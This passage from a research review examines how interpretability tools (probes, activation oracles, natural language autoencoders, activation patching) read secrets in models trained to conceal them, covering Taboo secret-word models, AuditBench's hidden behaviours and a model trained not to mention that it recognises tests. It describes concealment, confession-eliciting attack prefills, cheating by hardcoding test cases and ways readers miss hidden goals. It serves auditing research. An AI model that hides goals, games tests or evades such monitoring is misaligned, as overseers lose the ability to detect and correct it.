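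The probes may have learned to identify the 20 fine-tuned models instead of the words, because every model supplied both training and test examples. This is especially easy in the fixed-text condition, where the replies vary so little. If the probes did detect the words, the results would mean that the secret is equally readable in both versions and that the oracle's failure is due to the oracle itself. A good control would assign the 20 models to five groups at random, ignoring their words, and train the probe to predict the group. This probe could easily score nearly as well as the originals, although the original probes' transfer between versions is some evidence that they did more than identify models.

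A score this close to 100% would be a problem even with a perfect split, because it can hide a decline in the underlying signal. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) had this problem when it tracked more than 160 concepts through the training of a language model. The median accuracy of its linear probes was 65% on the untrained model, 99.8% at the first saved checkpoint and 99.9% at the last, so accuracy could no longer distinguish the checkpoints. The probes' margin, which measures how far examples lie from the boundary between classes, still changed, rising from 13.8 to 16.5 and then falling to 14.8. A secret could likewise become several times fainter without lowering a probe's accuracy. Reporting margins separately for cooperative and strict models would be an easy improvement, provided the probe is tested on models it hasn't seen.

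### Moved or weakened

The secret therefore did not stay equally readable to the base oracle. Determining whether it moved or weakened would require searching over layers and positions, but Bersia and Gaintseva took the oracle's input from one layer and only from the tokens of the reply.

The layer was a sensible choice, because Karvonen and colleagues found that activations from halfway through the network worked better on all three kinds of secret than activations from three quarters of the way through. But that result was an average over models trained one way, and the best layer can differ. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* found that, for six secret words including "moon" and "flag", explanations named the word more reliably for activations from an early layer than for those from layer 24, the only layer the autoencoder was trained on.

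The choice of tokens may matter more. Karvonen and colleagues got their best results on secret words from the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, and the reply tokens that Bersia and Gaintseva used come after it. In one of the base models that Torrielli and colleagues tested, explanations named the secret at 21% of the positions in the user's message and 15% of those in the reply. A strict model might represent its word while processing the request and stop once it has begun to refuse. The oracle would then have been given tokens that came too late, and the loss on extraction attempts would reflect a shift of the secret to earlier tokens.

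This might also help explain why the oracle scored 0% to 1% on the strict models' refusals, when Karvonen and colleagues' oracle had scored 21% on direct demands to the Gemma models. Their oracle received activations from the whole prompt, not the reply. The two studies also differ in the base model, in how much ordinary chat the secret-keepers saw, and in how they inserted activations into the oracle. Bersia and Gaintseva added them at layer 18 rather than after the second layer, and did not rescale them. Because of these differences, the gap in scores can't be attributed to stronger refusal training.

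The study is also small, with one base model and a single training run for each combination of word, version and mixture, always with the same seed. The drop on the oracle is too large and too consistent across words for an unlucky run to explain, but differences of ten points between individual models could easily be noise. All five secrets are single-token common nouns. The study compares training with refusals to training without them but doesn't vary the number of refusals (say, 50, 500 and 5,000), so it is unclear whether a small number causes the whole loss of readability or whether readability keeps falling with more refusal training.

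## Which layers and token positions carry the secret

The base oracle could no longer read the secret word in the strict models, but the word may still have been readable elsewhere. Hardening could have moved it in four ways, each requiring a different search.

| What changed | Example | What would recover the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The word fades at layer 18 but is clear at layer 10 | The same kind of reader at other layers |
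| Token position | The word is active during the user's question but not in the reply | Activations from earlier tokens |
| Kind of prompt | The word is active only when the user wants a hint | A different request |
| Direction | Layer 18 encodes the word in a new pattern | A probe retrained on hardened models |

The best evidence so far is that the strict models' secret is easier to read on some kinds of prompt than on others. With the logit lens, their secret word was easy to identify on hint requests but no easier than chance on extraction attempts, while the cooperative models' word stayed near the top of the ranking on both. But the base oracle also did worse on the strict models' hints, so some of the secret's readability may have been lost altogether.

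### Probes carried from one version to another

A change of direction is the easiest of the four to test, because it should make a probe trained on unhardened models fail on hardened ones. Bersia and Gaintseva ran this test as a robustness check, training each probe on one combination of version (cooperative or strict), data mixture and prompt type, then testing it on all the others. There were 16 combinations, excluding off-topic questions. They repeated the test at layers 4, 8, 18 and 33 of 36. With five possible words, random guessing would score 20%.

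The result is a 16-by-16 grid of accuracies for each layer. Bersia and Gaintseva describe the transfer as strong and conclude that the word leaves a trace that carries over between versions, mixtures and prompts. However, they discuss the grids as a whole and don't single out transfer from cooperative to strict models.

In each grid, only 64 of the 256 entries test the effect of hardening, by training a probe on the cooperative version and testing it on the strict one. Eight of those keep both the data mixture and the prompt type fixed. Another 64 entries test a probe on the same five fine-tuned models it was trained on, usually with a different type of prompt, and 64 more change the data mixture but not the version. An average over the whole grid could therefore be high even if probes did poorly on the eight entries that change only the version.

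If the eight are high, the word has not changed direction at that layer, at least for a linear probe. This result would be most informative on the fixed neutral text, where the oracle could read most cooperative models but almost no strict ones. It would mean that the strict models still contain the word in a form that a probe trained on cooperative models can use and the oracle can't. Comparing layers would also help, because if strict models suppress the word late, transfer should be good at layer 18 and worse at layer 33.

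High transfer is better evidence than the earlier probe scores because the probe is trained on cooperative models and tested on strict ones. But each test involves only five models, however many prompts they answer, and a probe that matched five models to five words at random would get them all right once in 120 tries. Agreement across mixtures makes luck unlikely. However, the cooperative and strict models for each word also share training material, which could explain the transfer. Ruling this out would require writing the hint conversations for the test models independently.

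The probe may also be detecting a permanent mark of fine-tuning instead of a word that the model is using. Earlier probes could identify the word even from replies about arithmetic. Adding off-topic questions to the grid would help test this. If a probe trained on hints also worked on arithmetic, its success on refusals would be poor evidence that the word was active in them.

Low transfer would also be ambiguous, because refusing might shift the activations of all five strict models in the same way and push them across the probe's boundaries, even if the differences between words stayed the same. Subtracting the average over the five words from each set of activations would remove that common shift. If the old probe still failed and a retrained one succeeded, the direction would have changed.

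None of this shows which tokens carry the word, because the probes received averages over the whole reply.

### Explanations at every token

Natural language autoencoders can be applied to one token at a time, so they are useful for locating a secret. Torrielli and colleagues generated an explanation for every token in 384 short transcripts from their "moon", "ship" and "snow" models, reading one layer about two thirds of the way through each model. The base models were Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

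The explanations contained the secret at 14% to 27% of token positions, depending on the base model, and another model's word at no more than 1.9%. The secret appeared in the text of only three transcripts.

In Llama, the user's message was more revealing than the reply, whereas in Gemma 3 27B the reply was slightly more revealing (28% of positions, compared with 24%). So where the secret is clearest depends on the model, but it is often readable before the model answers, which is what matters for an auditor.

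The informative positions are also fairly predictable. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple classifier to choose tokens using only their place in the conversation, such as whether they belong to the user's message or the markers before the reply. Reading the best 5% of positions, about three or four tokens per transcript, achieved 96% of the success of reading all of them, compared with 59% for random choice. When the classifier chose one token per transcript, that token gave a relevant explanation 96% of the time for Llama but only 33% for Gemma 3 12B, where a random token would have given one 28% of the time.

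*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a different method and offers further evidence that a secret can be readable before the reply. The study divided activations into regions and looked for regions that a secret-word model entered and its original model did not. It read 21 models at two of the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply, before any hint. A simple rule for picking regions found the secret in 13 of them. The results were strongest at layers 28 to 36, though the layer search did not cover every model. Trying more layers doesn't always help, since a search of six other layers for two models never ranked the secret better than 452nd.

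### The secret before the question

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found the secret even earlier. They used the same four base models, with 20 secret-word versions of each. For every token, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had an autoencoder describe the difference. The 20 user prompts were harmless requests unrelated to secrets, such as planning a birthday party.

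The secret word was easiest to recover from tokens before the user's request. In Qwen and Llama, the best positions were the markers around the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In Gemma 3 27B, they were the markers that open the user's turn. The secret was hardest to recover from Gemma 3 12B, where the signal was concentrated on the word "a" in "You are a helpful assistant." Tokens in the user's request revealed the secret less often, and the assistant's turn was the least informative part.

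Explanations of tokens in the system prompt often also revealed the concealment itself, with expressions such as "hint", "secret" or "guessing game". In most of the models, different tokens revealed the concealment and the secret word. A reader that looked at only one token might therefore learn that a model was hiding something but not what it was, or learn the word but not that the model was hiding it.

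As a control for secret words, the researchers counted how often each model's explanations named the other models' words. This was rare except for "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song". With Qwen, "book" appeared in 40% of the explanations for models that were hiding something else, so its appearance in explanations for the "book" model is weak evidence. The researchers had no similar control for the concealment vocabulary, which Claude Opus 5.5 had compiled. Fine-tuned models with no secret would provide one. The researchers did not compare their method with other readers on secret words. On models trained to give harmful advice, their method scored 2.7 out of 5, behind an activation oracle at 3.2 and an older method based on activation differences at 3.6.

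The model has not yet processed the user's request at these opening tokens, so it can't be retrieving the word to answer it. The word's presence there is more likely a permanent trace of narrow training. These models were trained with the recipe from the first Taboo study by Cywiński and colleagues, which included no ordinary chat to weaken such traces. More varied training data might remove the signal at the opening tokens, as it removed most of the off-topic trace in Bersia and Gaintseva's models.

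Differences in method could explain why two studies appear to disagree. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that explanations name the secret far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, while Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that turn the least informative. The first study gave its secret-word models prompts from the Taboo tests and read their activations directly. The second gave such models unrelated requests and read how their activations differed from the original model's. If a word becomes active only when the game comes up, it should be clear just before the reply to a Taboo prompt and absent there after an unrelated request. A permanent trace can appear at the opening tokens whatever the user goes on to ask.

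### What a reader of refusals can miss

An auditor who reads activations only at the refusal tokens could conclude that a model's secret is unreadable, even if it was readable a few tokens earlier. Averaging activations across tokens makes this mistake more likely. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, recovery of the secret word fell steadily as the researchers averaged over more tokens, because the word was concentrated in a few of them.

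Auditors have one advantage, because a hostile question can't change the model's activations earlier in the conversation. The activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point. Suppose a hardened model gives two hints about the moon and then refuses to name its word. Its activations during the hints are the same as if the user had never asked for the word, so a gate that switches the secret off when it detects a hostile question can't affect them. An auditor should therefore play the game first, then demand the word, and read the activations at every token of the conversation.

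Hardening, like any training, changes the weights, so it can still affect earlier tokens. None of these autoencoder studies compared models with different amounts of training against disclosure, so they can't show whether hardening moves a secret from the reply to the question or removes it from both. Anyone with Bersia and Gaintseva's cooperative and strict models could easily test this by giving both the same prompts and applying the same reader separately to the opening tokens, the user's message, the marker before the reply and the reply itself.

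### Copying activations between models

Finding a secret in a layer's activations doesn't show that the model could still use it. A causal test would copy activations from a weakly trained model into a hardened one and check whether hints or disclosures return. Nobody seems to have run this test on secret-keeping models, but *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) provides a close template.

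They ran an original model and its fine-tuned version on the same text. At a chosen layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's at every token, including each new token as the model wrote its reply. This is equivalent to a network with the original model's lower layers and the fine-tuned model's upper ones. Repeating this at many layers shows how many of the fine-tuned model's lower layers must be replaced before its behaviour reverts to the original's.

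On 100 harmful requests, copying made most of the safety-trained models refuse much less often, even though many fine-tuned layers still ran after the copied one. The refusal rate had fallen halfway to the original model's level when the copied layer was about 31% of the way through Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, but only at about 88% in Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B. If secret-keepers vary as much, the best layer for reading a secret in one base model may be a poor choice in another.

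For a secret-keeper, researchers would copy activations from the weakly trained "moon" model into the hardened "moon" model. If the hardened model suppresses the word in its last few layers, copying into a middle layer should change little, because the last layers still run afterwards. If it suppresses the word in the middle layers, disclosures should return once the copied layer is past that point. The weakly trained model has to disclose its secret often under the chosen attack, or there will be no disclosures to restore. Bersia and Gaintseva's cooperative models rarely disclosed theirs, so researchers using those models would have to look for the return of hints.

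If the hardened model gave hints again after the copying, the copied activations might have restored only its tendency to give hints, since the model already has "moon" stored in its own weights. *TULIP* (2026), a study of how to remove facts from models, raises this objection to earlier copying experiments and answers it by copying into a model that never learned the fact. The equivalent here would be to copy from the "moon" model into one hardened to hide "flag". Clues about tides would mean that the activations carried the word, while clues about national emblems would mean that they carried only the tendency to give hints.

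*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) moved a trained trait this way. It studied models that had picked up a preference, such as a favourite animal, from seemingly unrelated training data. Copying the outputs of certain components in the first half of the layers into a model without the LoRA adapter reliably recreated the preference, and this worked at a variety of token positions.

The copying should also run in the other direction. Sharma and Trivedi warn that a reversal at some layer doesn't prove that the trained behaviour is located below it, because the later layers may be unable to override what they receive. In their experiments, some behaviours took many more fine-tuned layers to install than to remove. For a secret, the reverse test would copy activations from the hardened "moon" model while it refuses into a weakly trained "flag" model. If the flag model began giving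 clues about the moon, the copied activations would still contain a usable form of the secret, even if the usual readers had missed it. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the activations might also carry the refusal. Copying only the activations at the tokens of the user's message, before the refusal begins, would reduce that problem and test whether the secret is still present there.

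## Hidden behaviours under two strengths of training against confession

An auditor of a real system is more likely to look for a tendency, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, than for a secret word. AuditBench is a collection of 56 models that hide such tendencies. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, taught each to a model in two ways, and hardened each result in two ways.

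All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that respond as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when its task appears to be generating synthetic data.

Half of the models were trained on transcripts of 3,000 conversations demonstrating their behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half were trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The document-trained models had therefore read descriptions of their behaviour, while the transcript-trained models had only seen examples of it.

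### Collecting confessions to train against

The confessions used for hardening came from a version of Claude Sonnet, not from these models. Sheshadri and colleagues instructed it to play PRISM-4, show the behaviour and deny having it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then thought up attacks, planned follow-up messages for each and carried out the conversations, once with prefills and once without. Its own prefills were too weak to force a confession, so the researchers gave it 15 to copy. One is an announcement that the assistant has received a truth serum, and another is the start of a private thought, "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of".

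For supervised hardening, a filter scored every reply from 1 to 10 for how much it confessed and rewrote any that scored 7 or more before the conversation continued. The model therefore trained on conversations in which the attacks had failed. For KTO, which also penalises confessions, the researchers ran filtered and unfiltered versions side by side and kept the cases where only the unfiltered reply confessed. Both methods also used 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour.

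The two recipes differ in more than the penalty. KTO used half the learning rate, and its adapters have twice the rank according to *WaXup* (2026), which trained adapters that make these models report their own behaviour. AuditBench therefore compares two different recipes, one stronger than the other, rather than one recipe at two strengths.

In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that before hardening, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained ones on about 9%. After hardening with KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) reports confession rates for the document-trained models under three system prompts. Models with supervised hardening confessed 4%, 7% and 22% of the time. Under the prompt that produced the 22% rate, the KTO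 models confessed 0.3% of the time.

In about 11% of the training pairs for the first KTO models, the desirable reply was mistakenly a user's message instead of an assistant's, so the models learned to continue past the end of their turn and invent the user's answer. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. The audit results below come from the corrected models, but results from other studies of the KTO models may depend on which release they used.

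The 9% before hardening shows how hidden behaviours differ from secret words. A model has to represent the moon to give good clues to "moon", but it can flatter everyone out of habit without representing the fact that it flatters. The transcript-trained models clearly showed their behaviours but rarely described them, even before training against confession. Some of them may have had no internal description of the behaviour for a reader to find.

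### What the auditing agent found

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools by giving them to an agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right. The default agent could only chat with the model and set its system prompt. Other versions had one extra tool each, and every version made 16 runs on each model.

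Five of the tools used activations. The logit lens, a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle each gave the agent readings from 50 fixed prompts. The other two steered the model by adding a vector to its activations while it wrote. One vector pushed the model towards honesty, and the other towards the state produced by a prefill that elicits confession. The table shows how far the five tools' average success rate was above or below the default agent's, in percentage points.

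| How the model learned its behaviour | Supervised hardening | KTO hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | within 1 point | −3.8 |

On document-trained models with supervised hardening, the activation-based tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of these models is sceptical of AI regulation when a specific law comes up. The default agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 with the autoencoder and 14 with the oracle. On KTO models, the tools gave no benefit on average.

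Hardening made much less difference to scaffolded text completion, a tool that uses no activations. A second model writes many varied openings, and the audited model continues them as plain text. On document-trained models, the agent with this tool succeeded 86.6% of the time after supervised hardening and 82.6% after KTO. The agent's overall average with the tool was 58.0%, so its success on transcript-trained models must have been only about 31%. The tool probably works by getting the model to reproduce the kind of document it was trained on.

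### From audit results to activations

The audit results in the table are only weak evidence that KTO hides the behaviour from readers of activations.

Honesty steering distorts the averages. It isn't a reader, and it lowered the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%, compared with 35.5% for the default agent. Steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. On document-trained models with supervised hardening, honesty steering scored 11 points below the default, which means the other four tools averaged about 51%, or 11 points above the default. If honesty steering lowered scores by a similar amount on each of the other kinds of model, the other four tools were only about one point below the default after KTO. With 14 models and 16 runs each, that is effectively no difference. So the other four tools probably stopped helping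 on KTO models but didn't do much harm.

A tool may still produce good evidence after it stops helping the agent, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. On a model that cheats at impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent saw these features but kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. The agent also has to confirm its suspicions by questioning the model, so if KTO made the models more evasive in conversation, the same clue would lead to fewer correct guesses.

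The researchers also tuned their tools only on models with supervised hardening. They used 12 models, covering 6 of the 14 behaviours, to choose how strongly to steer, which autoencoder readings to discard as incoherent and which logit-lens positions to keep. The tools' settings may therefore suit supervised hardening better than KTO. The 12 models are also among the 56 in the results, so the tools' scores on the supervised models are probably somewhat inflated.

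To measure the tools separately from the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model judge whether each tool output was strong evidence for the true behaviour. They report these scores only in a chart. The outputs also came from a single prompt, "What is your goal?", which a hardened model deflects. Secret-word models can refuse a direct question like this without recalling the word, and a model with a hidden behaviour can presumably do the same.

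### Reading the behaviour directly

Prasanna and colleagues provide the comparison that the audits lack. They applied a natural language autoencoder to the document-trained models to learn why student models, trained on the output of AuditBench models, confess much less when the teacher was hardened with KTO. They asked a question that invites a confession, wrote the opening of the reply, and had the autoencoder describe the activation at the opening's last token, just before the model would continue.

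Across 14 behaviours, the descriptions named the hidden behaviour 32% to 41% of the time for models with supervised hardening, depending on the system prompt, and 5% to 6% of the time for KTO models. Document-trained models with no hardening scored higher than either, so readability for this reader fell as hardening got stronger.

The comparison is unusually fair. The models share a base model, a set of behaviours and the documents that taught them. They were also given the same question and opening, so the autoencoder's output couldn't have relied on clues in replies the models had written themselves. The KTO models still had their behaviours and showed them on ordinary requests more often than the supervised models did, sometimes absurdly. For example, when asked to polish a sentence about a restaurant's prices, the animal-welfare model added advice to look into where the restaurant gets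 its ingredients.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* that makes it less likely that KTO distorts activations so much that every tool built for the original model fails. They rebuilt four AuditBench behaviours and tested whether linear probes fitted on the original model could still distinguish real things from fictional ones. On Qwen3-14B, the probes' AUC was 0.84 for the original model, 0.65 after the usual training on documents and 0.75 after KTO. On Llama 3.3 70B, it was 0.82 before KTO and 0.80 after. KTO left these unrelated beliefs about as readable as before, or more so. These results show no sign of a general breakdown, though autoencoders may be more fragile than linear probes.

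Prasanna and colleagues read only one layer at one token, so the description might be readable elsewhere. Their example opening, the one about a secret goal quoted above, had also been used in the AuditBench attacks to collect confessions. Both kinds of hardening therefore trained the models on what to write right after those words, and KTO explicitly penalised confessing there. If hardening takes effect only when the model detects an attack, the behaviour should be hardest to read after this opening. Repeating the measurement with openings that don't resemble the training attacks would show how much of the loss of readability is specific to those attacks.

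The choice of token also makes it hard to distinguish reading a model's secret from anticipating its confession. Just before a model names its goal, its activations partly encode the words it is about to write. Supervised models still confess fairly often, so the autoencoder may sometimes have been describing a confession the model was about to make. Without a prefill, the autoencoder rarely named the behaviour, even for these models. Comparing only the cases in which neither model goes on to confess would help.

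Prasanna and colleagues consider two explanations. KTO may have given the models a stronger tendency to conceal, or it may have reduced their "introspective access", roughly their awareness of their own behaviour. They favour the second because the autoencoder finds so little and the KTO models behave so oddly, but say they aren't fully confident.

The text-completion results count against a strong version of this explanation, in which KTO destroyed the model's knowledge of how PRISM-4 behaves. If it had, an agent relying on plain-text continuations should have done much worse on KTO models, but its success fell by only four points. The description seems to remain stored in the weights but to be active, and so readable, on fewer prompts when the model responds as the assistant.

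The two findings come from different measurements, though. The agent could also chat with the model, so the 82.6% does not measure plain-text output alone. All the activation readings above came from chat prompts. Running the autoencoder on activations from plain-text continuations, such as an unfinished report about PRISM-4, would test whether the behaviour becomes readable again outside chat.

### Comparing a model with its original

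An auditor who has both the suspicious model and the model it started from can look for differences between them. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two ways of doing this on AuditBench. One works on the weights. Any matrix of weight changes can be written as a sum of simple parts,

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

where each part responds to one input direction $v_i$, writes to one output direction $u_i$ and has strength $\sigma_i$. The method keeps only the strongest part, on the theory that fine-tuning concentrates the new behaviour there. It did much better than earlier methods on document-trained models and barely beat the baseline on transcript-trained ones.

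The other method, adversarial decoding, needs only the two models' scores for each possible next token. It exaggerates the differences between them, so words that fine-tuning made slightly more likely appear in the output even if they would normally be too unlikely. It performed about as well as the weight-based method. It also worked when a reference model with a safety prompt replaced the original model.

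*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) instead trains the suspect model a little further. The auditor has to guess a behaviour to test for, then fine-tunes between 3% and 25% of the model's parameters on it. A model that already has the behaviour then shows it more readily than one that doesn't. This distinguished seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, the model they were based on. Training too large a share of the parameters removed the difference, presumably because any model can learn the behaviour with enough training.

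These studies show that a hardened model can still carry detectable traces of its behaviour, but they mainly compare document training with transcript training, or a hardened model with its original. They don't show whether KTO leaves fainter traces than supervised hardening.

AuditBench's construction would make that easy to study. Because the behaviour and the hardening have separate adapters, anyone who has both could vary the strength of the hardening continuously:

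$$W_\lambda = W + B_1A_1+\lambda\,B_2A_2$$

Here $B_1A_1$ is the behaviour adapter and $B_2A_2$ is the hardening adapter. At $\lambda=0$ the model has no hardening, and at $\lambda=1$ it is the finished AuditBench model. Running the same reader at a series of values would show whether readability falls gradually or abruptly, and whether it falls before or after the confessions stop. Halving the strength of the hardening adapter is not the same as halving the training, but this method would at least hold the behaviour adapter fixed.

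### A model trained not to mention tests

Language models can often tell when they are being tested, and some say so in the reasoning they write before answering. If a newer model says so less often, it may have stopped noticing tests or only stopped mentioning them. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues built a model to help distinguish these two cases (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026). The secret here is whether the model has recognised the current prompt as a test. Because this changes from prompt to prompt, researchers can measure how readable the secret is within a single model.

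The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B in three stages. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models, the X100 series, that write the section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Qwen then used the sign, but also discussed at length whether it should. In the second stage, the researchers had another model edit 5,000 of Qwen's reasoning traces to remove any mention of tests or the sign, and fine-tuned Qwen on the edited versions. Finally, they used direct preference optimisation to train it to prefer edited traces to the originals, with extra pairs that rewarded including the sign on test prompts and leaving it out of ordinary conversations.

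The finished model mentions tests much less than the original. Across 16 sets of prompts, the share of reasoning traces in which the model called the prompt a test question fell from 10.1% to 3.4%, and the share in which it suspected the user of evaluating it fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. How often the model writes the sign still depends on what the system prompt says about evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it wrote the sign in 5% of answers when the system prompt identified it as an X100 model, and in 94% when the prompt added that it was being evaluated. When the prompt said that it was not being evaluated, the rate was below 1% on every set reported.

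Whether the model writes the sign depends on some internal judgement about the prompt, whereas a stock refusal does not. That judgement has to be active by the time the sign appears, however well the model has learned not to discuss it.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the sign from activations at earlier tokens, using only tools built on the original model. They tested ten linear probes, an activation oracle and the Jacobian lens, which resembles the logit lens but adds an estimate of how the remaining layers would transform the activation. All three kinds of tool worked best at the token just before the model starts reasoning. The table gives each tool's best median AUC at that token over four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is chance.

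| Reader | Best median AUC |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 0.717 |
| Linear probe | 0.661 |
| Activation oracle | 0.632 |

These scores are less impressive than they look. Each is the best score from many versions of the tool, and the format of one set of prompts gives away part of the answer. When the layer was chosen in the same way, activation directions unrelated to evaluation had a 95th percentile score of 0.692, higher than the best probe's score. With the oracle's special training switched off, the best version of the same question still scored 0.580.

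Donnelly and colleagues ran the readers only on the finished model, so they did not measure internal recognition after the documents, after the supervised stage or during preference training. For the document-only version, they did only a simple word count, on half of the prompt sets and with different sampling settings. The section sign appeared in 56% of that version's reasoning traces, compared with 0.5% of the finished model's. The later stages therefore changed what the model writes, but it is unknown whether its recognition of tests was ever easier to read, and so whether the suppression training made it harder.

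The readers may also have done badly because several of them target the idea of being evaluated, while the sign follows something narrower. The finished model wrote the sign on 72% of the prompts that the original model had labelled as test questions and on 17% of the rest. But it wrote the sign on only 11% of the prompts where the original had flagged the user as possibly evaluating it, compared with 24% of the others. A probe trained on the document-only model, with the sign as its label, would avoid this mismatch. Testing the probe on that model and then on the two later ones would show how suppression affects readability.

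Steering gave a more positive result. The researchers built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts contrasting a test with real use. Used as a probe before the reasoning began, it predicted the sign no better than chance, with a median AUC of 0.485. But adding it to the activations at six layers raised the rate of the sign on real users' prompts from 14.8% to 37.5%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.9%. Something close to the idea of a test can therefore still influence whether the model writes the sign.

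## Readers built from the concealing model

When a reader stops finding a secret, the model may have stopped representing it clearly, or the reader may have learned not to report it. The second explanation was unlikely for most of the oracles and autoencoders discussed so far, because they were built from original models that had no secret to conceal. But an auditor may not have the original model. A company checking its latest assistant might build an oracle from the assistant itself, partly because fine-tuning changes activations and a tool made for an older version could misread the new ones. If the assistant conceals something, the oracle is a further-trained copy of the concealing model.

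Comparing a weakly trained model with a hardened one then changes two things at once. Let $s(R,M)$ be how often reader $R$ names the secret of model $M$. Call the weakly trained model $M$, the hardened one $M'$, the reader built from the original model $R_0$ and the reader built from the hardened model $R'$. The drop in the score splits into two parts:

$$s(R_0,M)-s(R',M')=\underbrace{s(R_0,M)-s(R_0,M')}_{\text{lost from the model}}+\underbrace{s(R_0,M')-s(R',M')}_{\text{lost in the reader}}$$

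The first part is only what $R_0$ can no longer find, so some of it may come from a mismatch between the old tool and the new activations. An auditor who has only $R'$ sees a low score and can't tell which part caused it.

### Oracles that miss their own model's word

Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on a secret-keeper's activations made it worse at reading that model. For nearly all of their 20 secret-keepers, they trained a separate oracle on the model's activations, using the same questions and answers as for the base oracle. They then read each secret-keeper with the base oracle, the oracle trained on that model, and oracles trained on models that hid other words. The table shows the percentage of the time each kind of oracle named the secret when the user had asked for a hint, averaged over the words.

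| Secret-keeper | Base oracle | Other-word oracles | Own-word oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, secret-word data only | 94 | 71 | 35 |
| Cooperative, half chat | 78 | 73 | 66 |
| Strict, secret-word data only | 44 | 39 | 37 |
| Strict, half chat ("book", "flag" and "wave" only) | 48 | 47 | 44 |

The top row contains the study's headline numbers. Their chart's caption describes them as averages over all kinds of prompt, but they match only the results for hint requests. The averages over all five kinds are 64%, 35% and 14%. Without the off-topic questions, on which every oracle scores zero, they are 80%, 44% and 18%. The oracles rank in the same order, but the own-word oracle does relatively worse on the wider set of prompts.

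In that row, an oracle trained on any secret-keeper gets worse at reading secret-keepers in general, and much worse still at reading its own model's word. The general loss accounts for most of the drop on fixed neutral text, where the base oracle scores 68%, the other-word oracles 4% and the own-word oracle almost nothing.

For strict models, the word-specific loss is tiny. On hints, the own-word oracle scores two points below the others with secret-word data only, and for "wave" it scores higher. Scores had plenty of room to fall from 39%, so the loss isn't small because they were already near zero.

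The most likely reason is the oracle's training data, which consists mostly of questions about ordinary text. If a secret-keeper has "moon" faintly active whatever it reads, every activation the oracle trains on contains a trace of "moon". Because "moon" is almost never the right answer, the oracle learns to ignore it. If the word is active only during the guessing game, the oracle rarely encounters it in training and doesn't learn to ignore it. The cooperative models trained without chat are the only ones with a clear trace of the word on off-topic questions, and only their oracles have a large blind spot. Bersia and Gaintseva also suggest that the word's constant presence is the cause, though they don't compare the four kinds of model in this way.

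If so, the blind spot comes more from narrow training than from hardening. It would still mislead anyone who measured hardening this way. Suppose a researcher reads each model trained on secret-word data only with an oracle trained on that same model. The cooperative models score 35% and the strict ones 37%, so refusal training seems to make no difference. The base oracle scores 94% on the cooperative models and 44% on the strict ones. For the strict models, the formula above divides the 57-point drop into 50 points lost from the model and 7 lost in the reader. For the cooperative models, the whole 59-point drop is in the reader.

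One experiment shows this especially clearly because it keeps the activations fixed. Bersia and Gaintseva trained a cooperative model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", then gave the same activations to several oracles. On hints, the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" an average probability of 0.011 and "moon" 0.239. The oracle trained on the "moon" model gave "leaf" 0.069 and "moon" 0.143. Each oracle gave its own word a lower probability than the other oracle did. The base oracle gave "leaf" 0.060 and "moon" 0.320.

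The oracles' confidence does not indicate when they are wrong. When reading the cooperative "leaf" model's hints, the "leaf" oracle gave its top guess a probability of 0.86 in the example that Bersia and Gaintseva report, but gave "leaf" only 0.28. On the strict models' refusals, the oracles trained on strict models were almost certain of their answers, all of which were wrong, while the base oracle was so uncertain that it had no clear top guess.

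The study's main text describes each of these oracles as a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads, but the appendices describe adapters trained on the original Qwen3-8B, with only the activations coming from the secret-keeper. If the appendices are right, the oracles never had the secret-keepers' training against disclosure and learned their blind spots from activations alone. An oracle built on the secret-keeper's own weights would start with that training, which might make it a worse reader, but also with the secret, which might help.

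### Is the word still inside the oracle?

Bersia and Gaintseva argue that an own-word oracle still recognises the word and only fails to say it. Of their three kinds of evidence, the one that looks strongest supports this claim the least.

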